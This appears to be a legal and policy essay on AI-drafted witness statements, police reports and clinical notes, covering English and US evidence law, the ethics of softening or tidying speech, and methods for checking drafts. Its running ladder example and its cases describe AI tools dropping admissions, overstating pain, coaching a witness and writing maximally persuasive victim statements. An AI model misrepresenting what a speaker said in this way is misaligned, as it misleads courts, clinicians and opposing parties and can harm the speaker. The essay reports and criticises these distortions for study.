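On its face, the October wording would let a witness use AI to reword a sentence as long as the substance stayed the same. New South Wales forbids this. The ladder draft would fail even under the October wording, because the AI removed an admission and overstated the pain.

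The October version also depends on the witness noticing what the AI did. Spearing and colleagues found that errors in an AI draft can distort a reader's memory, so an honest witness could declare that AI had no influence and be wrong. A lawyer with the interview notes would be better able to tell whether it had, which is a reason to keep a lawyer's certificate as well.

### Objections to a declaration

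The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers (APIL), which campaigns for injured people, opposed the February proposal, though it agreed that AI should only correct the grammar and spelling in a trial statement. Legal Futures' *Declarations on AI in witness statements “would reduce efficiency”* reports APIL's warning that a formal declaration would add cost and delay by causing "satellite litigation", meaning disputes about how someone prepared a statement instead of about the case. APIL wanted guidance instead, including a reminder that AI can change a statement's meaning and tone.

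APIL also pointed out that a witness may rely on a document that AI helped to write. Suppose that before making a statement, the injured worker reads their medical note, in which an ambient scribe wrote "persistent pain". If the worker then uses that phrase, AI has arguably influenced the substance of the statement, even though the worker typed every word. Law360's *Lawyers Left Guessing On AI Influence In Witness Statements* reports a similar worry among lawyers that the October wording could cover routine preparation and research. The rule committee could deal with this by limiting the declaration to tools used to write the statement, though reading the note might still have changed the worker's memory of the pain.

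AI use is also hard to prove. Doughty Street Chambers' *The Dangers of Using AI to Assist with Witness Statements* doubts that people or software can reliably tell whether AI helped to write a document unless there is an admission, an audit trail or some obvious sign. It also sets out the argument that AI could help people with learning difficulties or little education to explain themselves. A strict ban on AI would probably be hardest on people who can't afford a lawyer to tidy their statements.

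These are better arguments for a short, clear rule than for no rule. APIL accepts the principle behind the declaration. Even a declaration that nobody can enforce would make some witnesses read their statements more carefully, but it would give the court no way to find out what had changed.

### A burial dispute and the missing first drafts

*Godwin v Godwin* (2026) shows how a court can deal with AI under the existing rules. Two brothers without lawyers disagreed about where to bury their father, and the court had ordered them to follow Practice Direction 57AC. One brother and his former wife said in their statements that a "digital assistant", meaning ChatGPT, had given them limited help with grammar, spelling and presentation. Each claimed to have written and uploaded a first draft, and both said that ChatGPT had not added, removed or rearranged any words.

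The judge was not convinced, because people don't usually call an AI tool a "digital assistant" in speech. The judge could not rule out that ChatGPT had supplied the phrase or that the brother had used it to obscure what he had done. The court had not received the first drafts. Passages quoted by Doughty Street Chambers show that the judge could not be sure either statement was in the witness's own words and approached both with caution. The court gave the statements less weight, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Godwin v Godwin* (2026).

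In those passages, the judge doesn't identify any fact that ChatGPT changed. The statements lost weight because nobody could check whether it had changed any. The first drafts might have settled that question in the witnesses' favour. *AI witness coaching derails UK rape trial* (2026), in the Queensland Law Society's magazine *Proctor*, advises lawyers to keep the first draft for this reason.

The judge also saw "no good reason" for two sophisticated people to use ChatGPT when they had an ordinary spelling and grammar checker. This leaves open how a court would treat someone who struggles to write.

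### Coaching and rhetoric in criminal cases

AI can influence a witness without drafting a statement. In June 2026 the Court of Appeal considered a rape trial in which the complainant was the only prosecution witness (*R v FGD*, 2026). Partway through cross-examination, a download of the complainant's phone revealed two documents containing a summary of their account and 24 questions a defence lawyer was likely to ask, with suggested answers. The complainant said they had used AI to prepare for court. Its output included a promise to show them "how strong and consistent your account actually is".

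English law forbids coaching witnesses, because it may lead even an honest witness to change the emphasis of their account. The trial judge decided that the complainant's use of AI was coaching and had made a fair trial impossible, and stopped the case. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision. The complainant had given their main account in a recorded police interview, apparently years before they used the AI, so the jury would have to consider its influence only on the answers in cross-examination. The complainant's phone also held everything the AI had suggested, whereas human coaching usually happens in private. The jury could see the documents and hear the complainant questioned about them.

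The court nevertheless said that witnesses should be "firmly discouraged" from using AI to prepare their evidence. In an extreme case, a judge might have to exclude evidence prepared this way. Complainants in sexual cases who use AI might also face a much wider search of their phones.

*R v Gibson*, decided that September, involved a deliberate charitable paraphrase. Dolan and Hill describe how a police officer gave Microsoft Copilot the transcript of a victim's interview and asked for "the most impactful victim personal statement possible". A victim personal statement tells the sentencing judge how a crime affected the victim. The officer's stated aim was to make the judge weep and to get the highest sentence.

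The Court of Appeal called this "deplorable" and said no criminal court should ever rely on a statement prepared in this way. But it did not reduce the sentence. The sentencing judge had relied only on the victim's fear that the attacker meant to kill her and on his wearing a balaclava, and the victim had mentioned both in the interview.

The transcript let the judges in *Gibson* separate the victim's evidence from Copilot's rhetoric, just as the earlier interview protected the complainant's evidence in *FGD*. The brother in *Godwin* had no similar record, although he may have used AI much more innocently than the officer.

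### Hearsay in the United States

Witnesses at American trials usually give their evidence aloud, so federal law has no close equivalent of the English own-words rule. A lawyer who wants to use a document must consider whether it is hearsay. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, which many states follow closely, hearsay is a statement made outside the current trial that a party uses to prove that its content is true. The rules exclude it unless an exception applies, mainly because the other side can't cross-examine a document.

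If the injured worker sues the ladder's manufacturer in federal court, the worker generally can't use the signed statement to prove that the ladder slipped, because it is hearsay. But the manufacturer can use it against the worker, because under Rule 801 a party's own statement is not hearsay when the opposing party offers it. This includes someone else's wording that the party has adopted, for instance by signing it. A claim against the employer would usually go through a state compensation system instead, which may have looser rules of evidence.

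Signing an AI draft can therefore hurt the worker more than it helps. If the AI has strengthened the claim, the stronger wording will be of little use to the worker at trial. But if it has changed "I might have been rushing" to "I was rushing", the manufacturer can read that sentence to the jury.

Rule 106 offers a partial remedy. When one side uses a statement, the other can insist that the jury also hear whatever else fairness requires. Since December 2023, the rule has covered spoken words and applied even over a hearsay objection. The worker could ask to play the recording that includes the "might", if someone had kept it.

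### Medical notes and business records

Rule 803 makes an exception for what people say to get medical care, because a patient has a good reason to tell a doctor the truth. It covers the patient's history, symptoms and the general cause of the problem, if they are relevant to diagnosis or treatment. It doesn't normally cover statements about who was at fault. The committee that drafted the rule explained that a patient's statement that he was hit by a car would qualify, but not his statement that the car ran a red light. Similarly, "I fell off a ladder" should qualify, but "my employer gave me a bad ladder" probably would not.

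This exception covers the patient's words but not the note that reports them. When one out-of-court statement contains another, each must be separately admissible. The note usually qualifies as a business record, a category that includes hospital records. To qualify, someone with knowledge must have made the note or supplied its information at or near the time of the events it records, and the organisation must routinely make and keep such records.

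A judge can still exclude a business record if the opponent shows that the source of the information, or the method or circumstances of preparation, makes it untrustworthy. A lawyer could use this rule to challenge a note written by an ambient scribe. The audit by Fox and colleagues would help raise the question of whether the note is trustworthy, but a judge would probably want evidence about the particular product or note, and the best evidence would be the recording.

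Accident reports are harder to admit as business records. In *Palmer v. Hoffman* (1943), a railway offered a statement about a collision from the train's engineer, who had since died. The Supreme Court held it inadmissible, although the railway took such statements routinely, because their main use was "in litigating, not in railroading". A statement that an employer or insurer takes from an injured worker for a possible claim could be excluded for the same reason.

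Whether a record is admissible can also depend on who supplied the information. In *Johnson v. Lutz* (1930), New York's highest court excluded a police report on a road accident because the officer had relied on bystanders. Unlike employees who supply information for their company's records, bystanders have no duty to get it right. More accurate notes would not have solved this problem, even if an AI tool had recorded the bystanders perfectly.

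### A witness who has forgotten

If a witness no longer remembers an event well enough to testify about it fully, the exception for recorded recollection allows their side to read an earlier record aloud. The witness must have made or adopted the record while the matter was fresh in their memory, and it must accurately reflect what they knew. Only the opposing side can have the record admitted as an exhibit, which stops the jury from taking it away and giving it more weight than live testimony.

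Police officers sometimes rely on this exception because a trial can take place years after an arrest. An officer who wrote the report personally can usually say that they no longer remember the events but recorded them accurately at the time, while an officer who used an AI draft can only say that they checked it. If they spent a minute on a long report, a defence lawyer can question how carefully they checked it. Comparing the report with the first draft, which California now requires police to keep, would show how much the officer changed.

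### Police reports in criminal trials

There is also an exception for public records, but it is much narrower for police reports in criminal trials. Prosecutors can't use it to introduce what officers observed or the findings of an official investigation. Congress was concerned that officers' accounts are less reliable than ordinary official records because officers and suspects are on opposing sides. In a civil case, either side can often use the exception to introduce an officer's own observations.

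In *United States v. Oates* (1977), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors could not avoid this limit by calling an official report a business record. Other courts have been more lenient about routine entries, such as serial numbers. Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), the Constitution also generally bars prosecutors from using a statement that someone made to help build a criminal case unless the defendant has had a chance to cross-examine that person.

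An AI-drafted police report will therefore rarely replace the officer's testimony at a criminal trial. The officer has to testify, and may have refreshed their memory from the report beforehand. The officer can still repeat any error in the report to the jury, perhaps sincerely believing that they remember it.

The evidence rules also protect only defendants who go to trial. Most American criminal cases end in guilty pleas, which prosecutors and defence lawyers negotiate largely on the basis of the police report, so a judge might never consider whether the report would have been admissible.

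### The Jencks Act and "substantially verbatim"

The Jencks Act, passed in 1957, lets the defence in a federal criminal trial demand a prosecution witness's earlier statements once that witness has testified. This covers any statement that the government holds and that concerns the subject of the testimony. The defence can then look for inconsistencies.

Congress had to define a "statement", because a witness should not have to answer for an investigator's wording. A written statement counts if the witness made it and signed, adopted or approved it. A recording or transcription also counts if it is "a substantially verbatim recital" of what the witness said and someone made it at the time. (The Act covers testimony to a grand jury separately.)

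The Supreme Court applied the definition in *Palermo v. United States* (1959). A government agent had summarized a meeting of three and a half hours in about 600 words. The Court held that prosecutors did not have to hand over the summary as the witness's statement. It explained that it would be unfair to confront witnesses with "the product of the investigator's selections, interpretations and interpolations". A summary can therefore fall outside the definition even if every sentence in it is accurate, because someone else chose what to include.

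By this standard, the transcript in a police report-writing tool should qualify, since the software makes it from a recording and keeps nearly every word. The narrative that the language model writes from the transcript probably would not qualify unless the witness approved it. If a police department kept only the narrative, the defence could lose the transcript, which is more useful for finding inconsistencies. Prosecutors have a separate constitutional duty to disclose evidence that favours the defendant, but they can do so only if somebody has kept the evidence and recognised its importance.

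A written account that a witness has approved need not follow the witness's words closely to count as their statement. In *Goldberg v. United States* (1976), the Supreme Court held that even a prosecutor's notes could be a witness's statement if the witness had adopted or approved them. A loose AI paraphrase that a witness signs likewise counts as their statement under this rule.

### Masson and a "material change in meaning"

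The best-known American ruling on altered quotations came in a libel case. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson sued the journalist Janet Malcolm and *The New Yorker* over a profile based on more than 40 hours of recorded interviews. Malcolm quoted Masson as saying that senior colleagues had thought of him as "an intellectual gigolo", a phrase that was not on the tapes. In the nearest recorded passage, Masson said that these colleagues liked talking to him in private but considered him too junior to be seen with.

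In *Masson v. New Yorker Magazine* (1991), the Supreme Court considered when changing a quotation makes it false. Masson argued that any change beyond correcting grammar or syntax was enough. The Court rejected this, because writers who work from notes, and even from tapes, have to edit speech to make it readable. But it also rejected the lower court's view that a writer could put invented words in quotation marks if they were a reasonable interpretation of what the speaker had said. Readers normally take quotation marks to mean that the words are the speaker's own.

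The Court's test was whether the alteration caused "a material change in the meaning conveyed by the statement". It compared the six disputed passages with the tapes and found that a jury could decide that five had changed materially. The sixth was a harmless remark about why Masson had changed his name. In one of the five, Masson had spoken the key words, but the Court thought Malcolm could have changed their meaning by leaving out part of the surrounding answer.

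This is a useful way to think about first-person statements drafted by AI, because "I am still in pain" has the same effect on a reader as a quotation. But *Masson* does not govern official records. As a public figure, Masson also had to prove that Malcolm knew the quotations were false or recklessly ignored the risk, and a jury found for Malcolm in 1994. An officer who carelessly approved an AI draft might well have materially changed the speaker's meaning without being liable for libel.

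### When nobody said the words

The hearsay rules apply to statements by people. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court considered a Google Earth image with a marker at the place of an arrest. The court held that the marker was not hearsay because the program had placed it automatically from the coordinates. It would have been hearsay if a person had placed and labelled it. The party using the marker might still have to show that the program worked reliably.

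An invented sentence in an AI draft is harder to classify because no person said it, but the draft presents it as a person's words. Once that person signs the draft, the law will normally treat the sentence as theirs. Without a signature, a court would have to decide whether the sentence was a bad report of human speech or the output of a machine.

In September 2026, an Arizona appeals court upheld a man's manslaughter conviction but ordered a new sentencing (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer’s sentencing unfair*). The judge had sentenced him to ten and a half years after watching an AI-generated video in which the dead victim appeared to forgive him. The victim's sister had imagined the words. Everyone knew the video was artificial, but it still presented her ideas as coming directly from the victim, and the judge had treated the forgiveness as genuine.

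The ruling suggests that a disclaimer may not be enough when a document attributes words to someone who never said them. But it concerned fairness in sentencing, so it doesn't settle when AI-drafted statements are admissible.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would apply the reliability requirements for expert testimony to machine-generated evidence offered without an expert, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. An expert witness's opinion must rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. Without the new rule, a party might avoid these requirements by presenting a machine's conclusion without an expert. The federal judiciary published the proposal in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It is not in force, and on the usual timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

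Rule 707 would apply most clearly to software that, for example, examined photographs of the ladder and concluded that a bracket had failed. It would probably not apply to a paraphrase of what the worker said, because that evidence would not normally come from an expert. An AI transcript of a barely audible recording could be harder to classify.

### The ladder draft under each test

The worker said, "I think the ladder slipped. I might have been rushing. It doesn't hurt that much, most days." The AI wrote, "The ladder slipped. I am still in pain." The table assumes the worker signed the draft unless it says otherwise.

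| Test | What it depends on | Result for the ladder draft |
|---|---|---|
| English own-words rule | Whose words they are | Likely breach, since the worker never said "I am still in pain" and the AI chose what to leave out |
| Proposed English declaration | Whether AI influenced the substance | The worker could not truthfully make it |
| Hearsay | Who offers the statement, and why | The worker generally can't use it to prove the ladder slipped, but the manufacturer can use it against the worker |
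| Recorded recollection | Whether the witness can vouch for it | Doubtful, because the worker only thought that the ladder slipped |
| Business record | How and why an organisation made it | Doubtful if the employer took it mainly for a legal claim |
| Jencks Act, signed | Whether the witness approved it | Counts as the worker's statement, despite the changes |
| Jencks Act, unsigned | How close it is to the spoken words | Probably doesn't count, because it leaves out so much |
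| *Masson* | Whether the meaning changed materially | Probably fails, especially over the missing admission and the pain |
| Proposed Rule 707 | Whether a machine's conclusion is reliable | Probably doesn't apply |

A better draft would not meet every legal requirement either. "The worker thinks the ladder slipped and may have been rushing. On most days it does not hurt that much" should easily pass the *Masson* test, because it keeps the meaning. But it is in the third person, which isn't allowed in an English trial statement. An American court would also treat it as hearsay if the worker offered it to prove that the ladder slipped, and would treat even a perfect recording of the worker the same way.

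A lawyer who wants to treat the unsigned ladder draft as the worker's words has to show how close it is to what the worker said. Once the worker signs it, the manufacturer and the defence in a criminal trial can treat it as the worker's own statement. The worker can still explain that an AI chose the wording, but the jury may wonder why they signed it.

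## When tidying or softening is acceptable

Most rewording in official records never comes before a judge, so doctors, police officers and the companies that make drafting tools have to decide for themselves how much to allow. Many decent people would tidy a nervous speaker's account without hesitation, and they have good arguments for doing so.

### The case for charity

Speech usually looks worse on paper than it sounded. *The Art of Quotation in the Age of Automated Transcription*, an article about journalism in The Fine Print, mentions a man who asked the site to quote him very literally. The site left in every "um" and "totally", and he said afterwards, "Oh, I thought you were kind of owning me." An injured worker whose income depends on sounding sensible has more to lose from a literal transcript than this man did when he spoke to a gossip column.

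In medicine, a literal quotation can affect treatment. *Beyond Words* (Wilfand and Grubbs, 2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Anna Goddu and colleagues, in which medical students and junior doctors read about a fictional man with sickle cell disease, a painful blood disorder. In one note he arrived at hospital "with 10/10 pain in arms and legs", and in the other "stating he has 10/10 pain 'all up in my arms and legs'". The second note was closer to his words, but those who read it thought worse of him and were less likely to prescribe pain medication. The notes differed in other ways too, so the experiment can't show how much of the harm came from the quotation.

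*Testimonial Injustice* (2021) identified three ways in which doctors signal disbelief, based on 600 notes from a US clinic. They put a patient's word in quotation marks, as in a "reaction" to a drug. They choose verbs such as "claims" or "insists". They also report symptoms as hearsay, writing that a patient says she has a headache rather than that she has one. A computer search of 9,251 notes found that the odds of a quotation were 48% higher for Black patients than for white patients, and the odds of a doubting verb were 25% higher. Notes about women were more likely than notes about men to contain quotations, but not the other two signals.

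Several of the same researchers later searched 13 million notes from one health system for a narrower set of terms, including "claims", "insists" and "poor historian" (a patient who gives an unclear history). *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility* (Beach, Harrigian and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.82% of the notes contained terms that undermined the patient's credibility. But the odds of such terms were 29% higher for Black patients than for white patients, after adjusting for age, insurance, mental illness and other factors.

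*Epistemic Injustice and Illness* explains what philosophers call testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads a listener to believe someone less than they should. The best defence of charitable paraphrase is that it can correct for this prejudice. If readers will unfairly doubt a speaker, a drafter who makes the speaker sound more credible may leave those readers with a more accurate belief than a literal record would.

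Equality is another argument for tidying. According to *For the Record*, some suspects in England and Wales give the police a prepared statement and decline to answer questions, which puts an account they control on the official record. Mostly, these are people who can pay for a private lawyer. Witnesses don't receive a caution before they speak, and may not realise how others will use their words. An AI tool that tidies a cleaner's rambling answer arguably provides a little of the help that wealthier people get from their lawyers.

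### The case against

Doubts, admissions and inconsistencies are evidence. Someone deciding why a worker fell needs to know that the only witness wasn't sure. If every draft sounds certain, readers can't tell a confident witness from a hesitant one. Once they know that the software writes that way for everyone, they will also give less weight to a confident witness's "I saw it slip."

People trust a record largely because its writer was not trying to persuade them. If they learned that drafters routinely improved statements, they would discount the statements, probably most heavily those of speakers they already distrusted. Charitable paraphrase would then do little to correct testimonial injustice and might make it worse.

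A drafter who is generous to one party may disadvantage another, whose side the drafter has usually not heard. In a child protection case, softening a parent's account of losing their temper could leave a child in danger.

Softening can hurt the speaker as well. *Implying implausibility and undermining versus accepting peoples’ experiences of suicidal ideation*, a study of emergency departments, describes a patient whose suicide attempt was recorded as "impulsive", although she disagreed. It warns that when a record plays down what a patient has been through, the next clinician may miss the risk.

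Even experts in stigmatising language can soften the facts along with the tone. *Artificial Intolerance* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) pairs stigmatising and neutral versions of the same medical notes. In one pair, a patient who "frequently overuses oxycodone and runs out early" becomes one who "sometimes requires more oxycodone than prescribed". The neutral version removes the blame, but it also makes the overuse sound less frequent and omits that the patient runs out early, which the next prescriber needs to know because an overdose of this opioid can kill. "Often takes more oxycodone than prescribed and runs out early" would have removed only the blame.

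Huang and colleagues gave such notes to nine language models, including GPT-5.4, and found that a single stigmatising sentence shifted their decisions, generally towards less intensive treatment. This is a good reason to care about tone, since AI tools increasingly read records as well as write them. But where the paired notes also differed in their facts, some of the shift may have been a reasonable response to that difference.

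The speaker may have to defend the drafter's words. *For the Record* quotes from the 1999 trial of Harold Shipman, a doctor who murdered his patients, in which a barrister questioned a witness about a statement the police had written. The barrister seemed unable to believe that an officer might have recorded the witness inaccurately, and treated the discrepancy as the witness's fault. A worker who signed a statement saying "I am still in pain" could face similar questions.

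The case for charitable paraphrase is much stronger when it changes how people sound than when it changes what they say. The research on disbelief mostly concerns wording the record-taker chose, such as "claims" or a pointed quotation. It gives no reason to think that removing a speaker's own doubts would make readers' beliefs more accurate.

### Whose doubt is it?

Software that searches for stigmatising words can easily confuse a doctor's doubt about a patient with the patient's own doubt. In *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 66,297 sections of AI-drafted notes from clinics at the University of California, Irvine with the versions that clinicians signed. They searched for 251 terms and found at least one in 21.4% of the draft sections and 24.0% of the signed ones. They concluded that clinicians' editing can add more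 stigmatising language than it removes.

However, two of the three most common terms in the drafts were "believes" and "unsure". If a patient says they are unsure when the pain began, that hedge belongs in the note. A tool that used this list to clean up notes would delete such hedges along with the insults.

Clinicians added the word "states" most often, then "apparently". They may have been casting doubt on their patients, or they may have been making clear that something the AI had presented as established fact was the patient's account. Zhou and colleagues had no recordings, so they couldn't tell which.

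Beach and colleagues would replace "poor historian" with a specific statement such as "patient is uncertain of some details", which records the doubt without discrediting everything else the patient says. They also want AI note-writing tools to avoid insinuations, but without stopping doctors from recording genuine concerns about a patient's account. That caution is sensible because banning words can suppress information. *Efficient Detection of Stigmatizing Language in Electronic Health Records via In-Context Learning* warns that clinicians who resent a detection tool might leave out relevant details to avoid triggering it.

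### How court interpreters handle tone

Court interpreters' codes require them to put accuracy before charity when a witness stumbles. Washington Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) tells them not to make anyone sound "more articulate, polite, or logical" than they did in their own language. Interpreters may not change "No" to "No, Your Honor" or "uh-huh" to "yes", or add "I think" or "probably". They should not offer two translations of one word, such as "eyeglasses or spectacles", because that could make a confident witness seem hesitant.

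Other states have similar rules. Under Indiana Courts' *Interpreter Code of Conduct and Procedure & Disciplinary Process* (2021), interpreters must keep slang and obscenities, and may not "tone down, improve, summarize, or edit" a statement or correct a witness's mistakes, even obvious ones. The Iowa Legislature (2024) also requires interpreters to preserve a speaker's ambiguities. Nevada Courts (2025) also require interpreters to keep tone and style, but a court may allow exceptions where communication would otherwise fail.

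Washington Courts present accurate interpretation as a form of fairness to people who speak little English. Interpreters must put them on an "equal linguistic footing" with fluent speakers. If a witness hesitates in Spanish, the interpreter should convey that hesitation in English, just as the jury would hear a native English speaker hesitate. Polishing the answer would give the witness an advantage that native speakers don't have.

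Accuracy doesn't require a literal translation. Indiana Courts reject word-for-word interpreting where it distorts the meaning. If a witness uses a word that could mean "foot" or "leg", Washington Courts tell the interpreter to ask for clarification.

Court interpreting is only partly comparable to AI drafting. An interpreter doesn't normally shorten testimony, whereas a clinical note has to be much shorter than the consultation. The judge and jury can also watch the witness while the interpreter speaks. But a summary can still keep the speaker's uncertainty, so the interpreter's rules about tone and doubt apply well to drafters, though the ban on summarising does not.

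### Recorders and advocates

The argument from equality does not account for the difference between a recorder and an advocate. An advocate openly takes a client's side, and can stress the helpful facts and put the unhelpful ones in context. Readers allow for this. A recorder serves everyone who will rely on the document, including the other side.

Interpreters' codes separate interpreting from representing a party. Queensland Courts' *guideline working with interpreters in courts and tribunals* puts an interpreter's duty of accuracy to the court above any duty to a party, even one that hired the interpreter. In Indiana, an interpreter who is also a lawyer should not act as both in the same case.

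AI makes it easy to mix recording with advocacy. A union might use one chatbot conversation to take down an injured worker's account and write a letter supporting the claim. The request for a persuasive letter could then influence the account. Finishing the record first, in a separate conversation, would be a simple precaution. People who can't afford a lawyer need an advocate, but a recorder who secretly acts as one is a poor substitute, because the other side doesn't know there is an argument to answer.

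### Four edits

A reasonable working rule is that a drafter may reword a statement if the change would not affect a decision-maker's view of the facts and the speaker would recognise the result as their own.

| Edit | Effect on the view of the facts | Would the speaker recognise it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I, um, fell" becomes "I fell" | Usually none | Yes | Passes |
| "Claims to be in pain" becomes "says they are in pain" | None, compared with what the speaker said | Yes | Passes if "claims" was the drafter's word |
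| "I think the ladder slipped" becomes "The ladder slipped" | An uncertain cause becomes a settled one | Quite possibly | Fails |
| "I might have been rushing" disappears | A possible cause disappears | Quite possibly, with relief | Fails |

The edit to "claims" shows that the rule needs a fixed point of comparison, which is what the speaker actually said. Readers respond to words that express doubt, so replacing "claims" could well change a decision-maker's view. The edit is still acceptable because the patient never said "claims", so replacing it brings the record closer to the source. If the worker had said "The foreman claims he checked the ladder", the word would be the worker's own and should stay.

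Even "says" is not always neutral, because *Testimonial Injustice* counts reported speech as a possible sign of disbelief. A police report often needs the verb because it mixes several people's accounts, but a clinical note may not need it in the Subjective section, where readers already expect the patient's account. Treating everyone alike matters most. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* points out that doctors have written "denies" and "complains" for nearly 200 years and may not mean them as insults, but its study of 54,936 hospital admission notes found that doubting language was more common for Black patients than for white ones.

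The edits that remove "I think" and the admission show why the speaker's approval is not enough. The worker might happily recognise "The ladder slipped" as their own account, because it is close to what they said and better for their claim. *For the Record* also argues that signing a statement gives witnesses an illusion of control, since few will correct a police officer to their face. Approval protects speakers from a drafter who attributes strange or insulting words to them, but the part of the rule about facts is needed to protect other people.

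### Where the rule is hard to apply

Even an "um", a pause or a repetition can matter. Small edits also add up, and removing thirty hesitations can make a struggling witness sound assured even if removing any one of them would change nothing. A drafter should therefore apply the rule to the whole statement as well as to each edit, and keep the hesitations in answers that the case depends on.

A drafter may not know who the decision-maker will be. A doctor treating a sprained wrist has little use for the patient's remark "I might have been rushing", and could fairly leave it out of a short note. The omission matters much more if an insurer reads the note a year later. Drafters can't prepare for every reader, but they can usually foresee a compensation claim after an accident at work.

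Professional vocabulary can cause other problems. *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* describes a clinician who asked whether a patient could hear any voices. The AI scribe wrote "denied auditory hallucinations", which the clinician thought was a very good interpretation. But according to the study, the phrase may imply an assessment that the clinician did not make in that form. A patient might also not recognise the phrase, and could take "denied" as an accusation. "Said they do not hear voices" is nearly as short and avoids both problems.

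Dialect is harder still. Changing "all up in my arms and legs" to "in his arms and legs" keeps the location of the pain and may protect the man from a prejudiced reader. But an interpreter's code would forbid the change, and a drafter who doesn't know the dialect may get the meaning wrong, as Philadelphia's court reporters often did. The standard English wording seems acceptable in a medical note, which summarises what every patient says, if the clinic treats everyone's speech the same way. A witness statement should keep the speaker's own words.

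Some true details can help or harm depending on the reader. *Exploring the Patient's Lifeworld* found that facts such as unemployment or unstable housing can make patients feel seen but can also stigmatise them. The working rule doesn't settle whether to include these facts, because the patient would recognise them as true. A clinician can include those that bear on the patient's care and state them without comment.

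### Alternatives to silent softening

If a statement sounds unfairly bad, the simplest solution is to ask the speaker about it. A worker who said they might have been rushing may explain, when asked to say more, that a supervisor had told them to finish by five. That explanation helps the worker more than deleting the remark would, and the employer can check it. The record should keep the first answer next to the explanation, so that readers can see what the worker said before the follow-up question.

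Speakers can also agree to a tidier version. The Fine Print describes how the writer Rosecrans Baldwin wanted to use a marvellous but disjointed monologue in a book, and asked the speaker's permission to make small cuts while preserving all the ideas. This is a good model for tidying style, but the speaker's consent can't justify removing an admission that someone else relies on.

When nobody can ask the speaker about an edit, the drafter can mark it. A note at the top might read, "Fillers removed; expressions of doubt kept." Square brackets can show added words, as in "It [the ladder] slipped." The marks need a key, because police typists in England have used a row of dots to mean several different things. Too many marks would make a statement tiring to read, so it makes sense to cover routine edits in the note and mark only those that could affect the meaning.

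The third option is to leave the record unchanged and write a separate supporting letter. Its author could say that the worker is shy, that English is their third language, and that the crew was two people short that day, if these things are true. The letter can be as sympathetic as its author likes, because readers can see from the signature and heading that it is written on the worker's behalf. Workers used to need a lawyer, a charity or an articulate friend to write such a letter. A language model can now help them draft one in a few minutes, and the insurer can read it beside an unaltered account of the fall.

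## Checking a draft against what was said

The most obvious way to check an official statement is to show it to the person who made it. The speaker knows what they meant, and usually has to sign the statement anyway. But people often don't notice changes to their words.

### What signers notice

In *Witnesses' failure to detect covert manipulations in their written statements*, Sagana, Sauerland and Merckelbach (2017) showed 101 people a short film of an assault at a bus stop. Each person typed an account of it, and the researchers secretly changed up to four details. For example, a bystander's brown hair became red, or the attacker pushed the victim to the ground instead of into the bus stop. The participants later read their altered statements and answered questions about them, including the changed details.

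| Time between writing and rereading | Changes noticed while reading or answering | Total, after hearing that some statements had been altered |
|---|---|---|
| Under 30 minutes | 74% | 89% |
| Two days | 75% | 88% |
| One month | 37% | 54% |

Small, plausible changes were easy to miss. In the film, the bystanders rode away on their bicycles. After a month, only about one person in ten noticed that their statement now described the bystanders as walking away.

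These participants had two advantages over someone who signs an AI draft. They had written the original themselves, and an interviewer drew their attention to each altered detail. But a worker who signs a draft minutes after speaking should remember more than a witness who waits a month. The researchers changed details without deleting any, so the experiment doesn't show how often people notice a missing admission.

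How people review a statement also affects how many errors they catch. Sagana and colleagues describe a 2007 experiment in which participants knew they were looking for mistakes. Those who read their statement aloud found 71.6% of the changes, while those who listened to the experimenter read it found 15%. An interviewer who reads a draft to a tired witness and then asks for a signature is therefore using a weak check. For a witness who can't read well, playing back the recording of each important answer might work better.

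A reminder to check carefully may not help much. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warned participants noticed sooner, but no more often, that researchers had switched the face they had picked. Choosing a face is very different from reading a statement, so this is weak evidence. Missing a change can also have lasting effects. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, many participants accepted altered versions of their own answers on the spot, and most of them later gave answers that differed from their original ones.

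### What clinicians catch

Biro and colleagues studied how well doctors check AI-drafted replies to patients. They gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with draft replies, four of which contained errors, according to PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians did not adequately address the errors.

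In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, doctors did better at correcting an obvious fabrication. An audit of 50 AI drafts found one that recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians removed the false entry, and the one who didn't was the least experienced.

The same audit found six omissions. Of the notes the physicians had written without AI, 58% left out the same item. The researchers suggest that the missing items were not very important. That may be true of these six, but doctors also leave out much of what patients bring up themselves, so the fact that a doctor and an AI both left something out doesn't prove that the omission is harmless.

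Checking is still worthwhile. Another article called *For the Record*, a review of voice technology in dentistry and wider healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%.

### Checking claim by claim

Software can make the comparison more systematic by breaking both texts into single claims. A claim is a statement that can be right or wrong on its own, so "I fell and hurt my foot" contains two. The check has four steps:

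1. Split the draft into claims.
2. Split the source into claims.
3. Look for support in the source for each claim in the draft. A claim without support is an addition or a distortion.
4. Look in the draft for each claim in the source. A claim that isn't there is an omission.

Steps 3 and 4 each produce a score:

precision = supported claims in the draft / all claims in the draft

recall = source claims present in the draft / all claims in the source

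A draft can score perfectly on precision and badly on the other measure. The injured worker said, "I think the ladder slipped. I might have been rushing. It doesn't hurt that much, most days." The AI wrote, "The ladder slipped. I am still in pain." A lenient checker could accept both claims in the draft, since the worker did mention the ladder slipping and some pain. Precision would then be 2/2, or 100%.

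Recall is much lower. The source contains four details that a reader would need.

| Detail in the source | Present if hedges don't count? | Present if hedges count? |
|---|---|---|
| The worker thinks the ladder slipped | Yes | No |
| The worker might have been rushing | No | No |
| The pain is not that bad | No | No |
| That is so on most days | No | No |
| **Recall** | **1/4 (25%)** | **0/4 (0%)** |

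If hedges count, precision also falls to 50%, because the worker never said definitely that the ladder slipped. A faithful version would read, "The worker thinks the ladder slipped and may have been rushing. On most days it does not hurt that much." This version scores 100% on both measures, whether or not hedges count.

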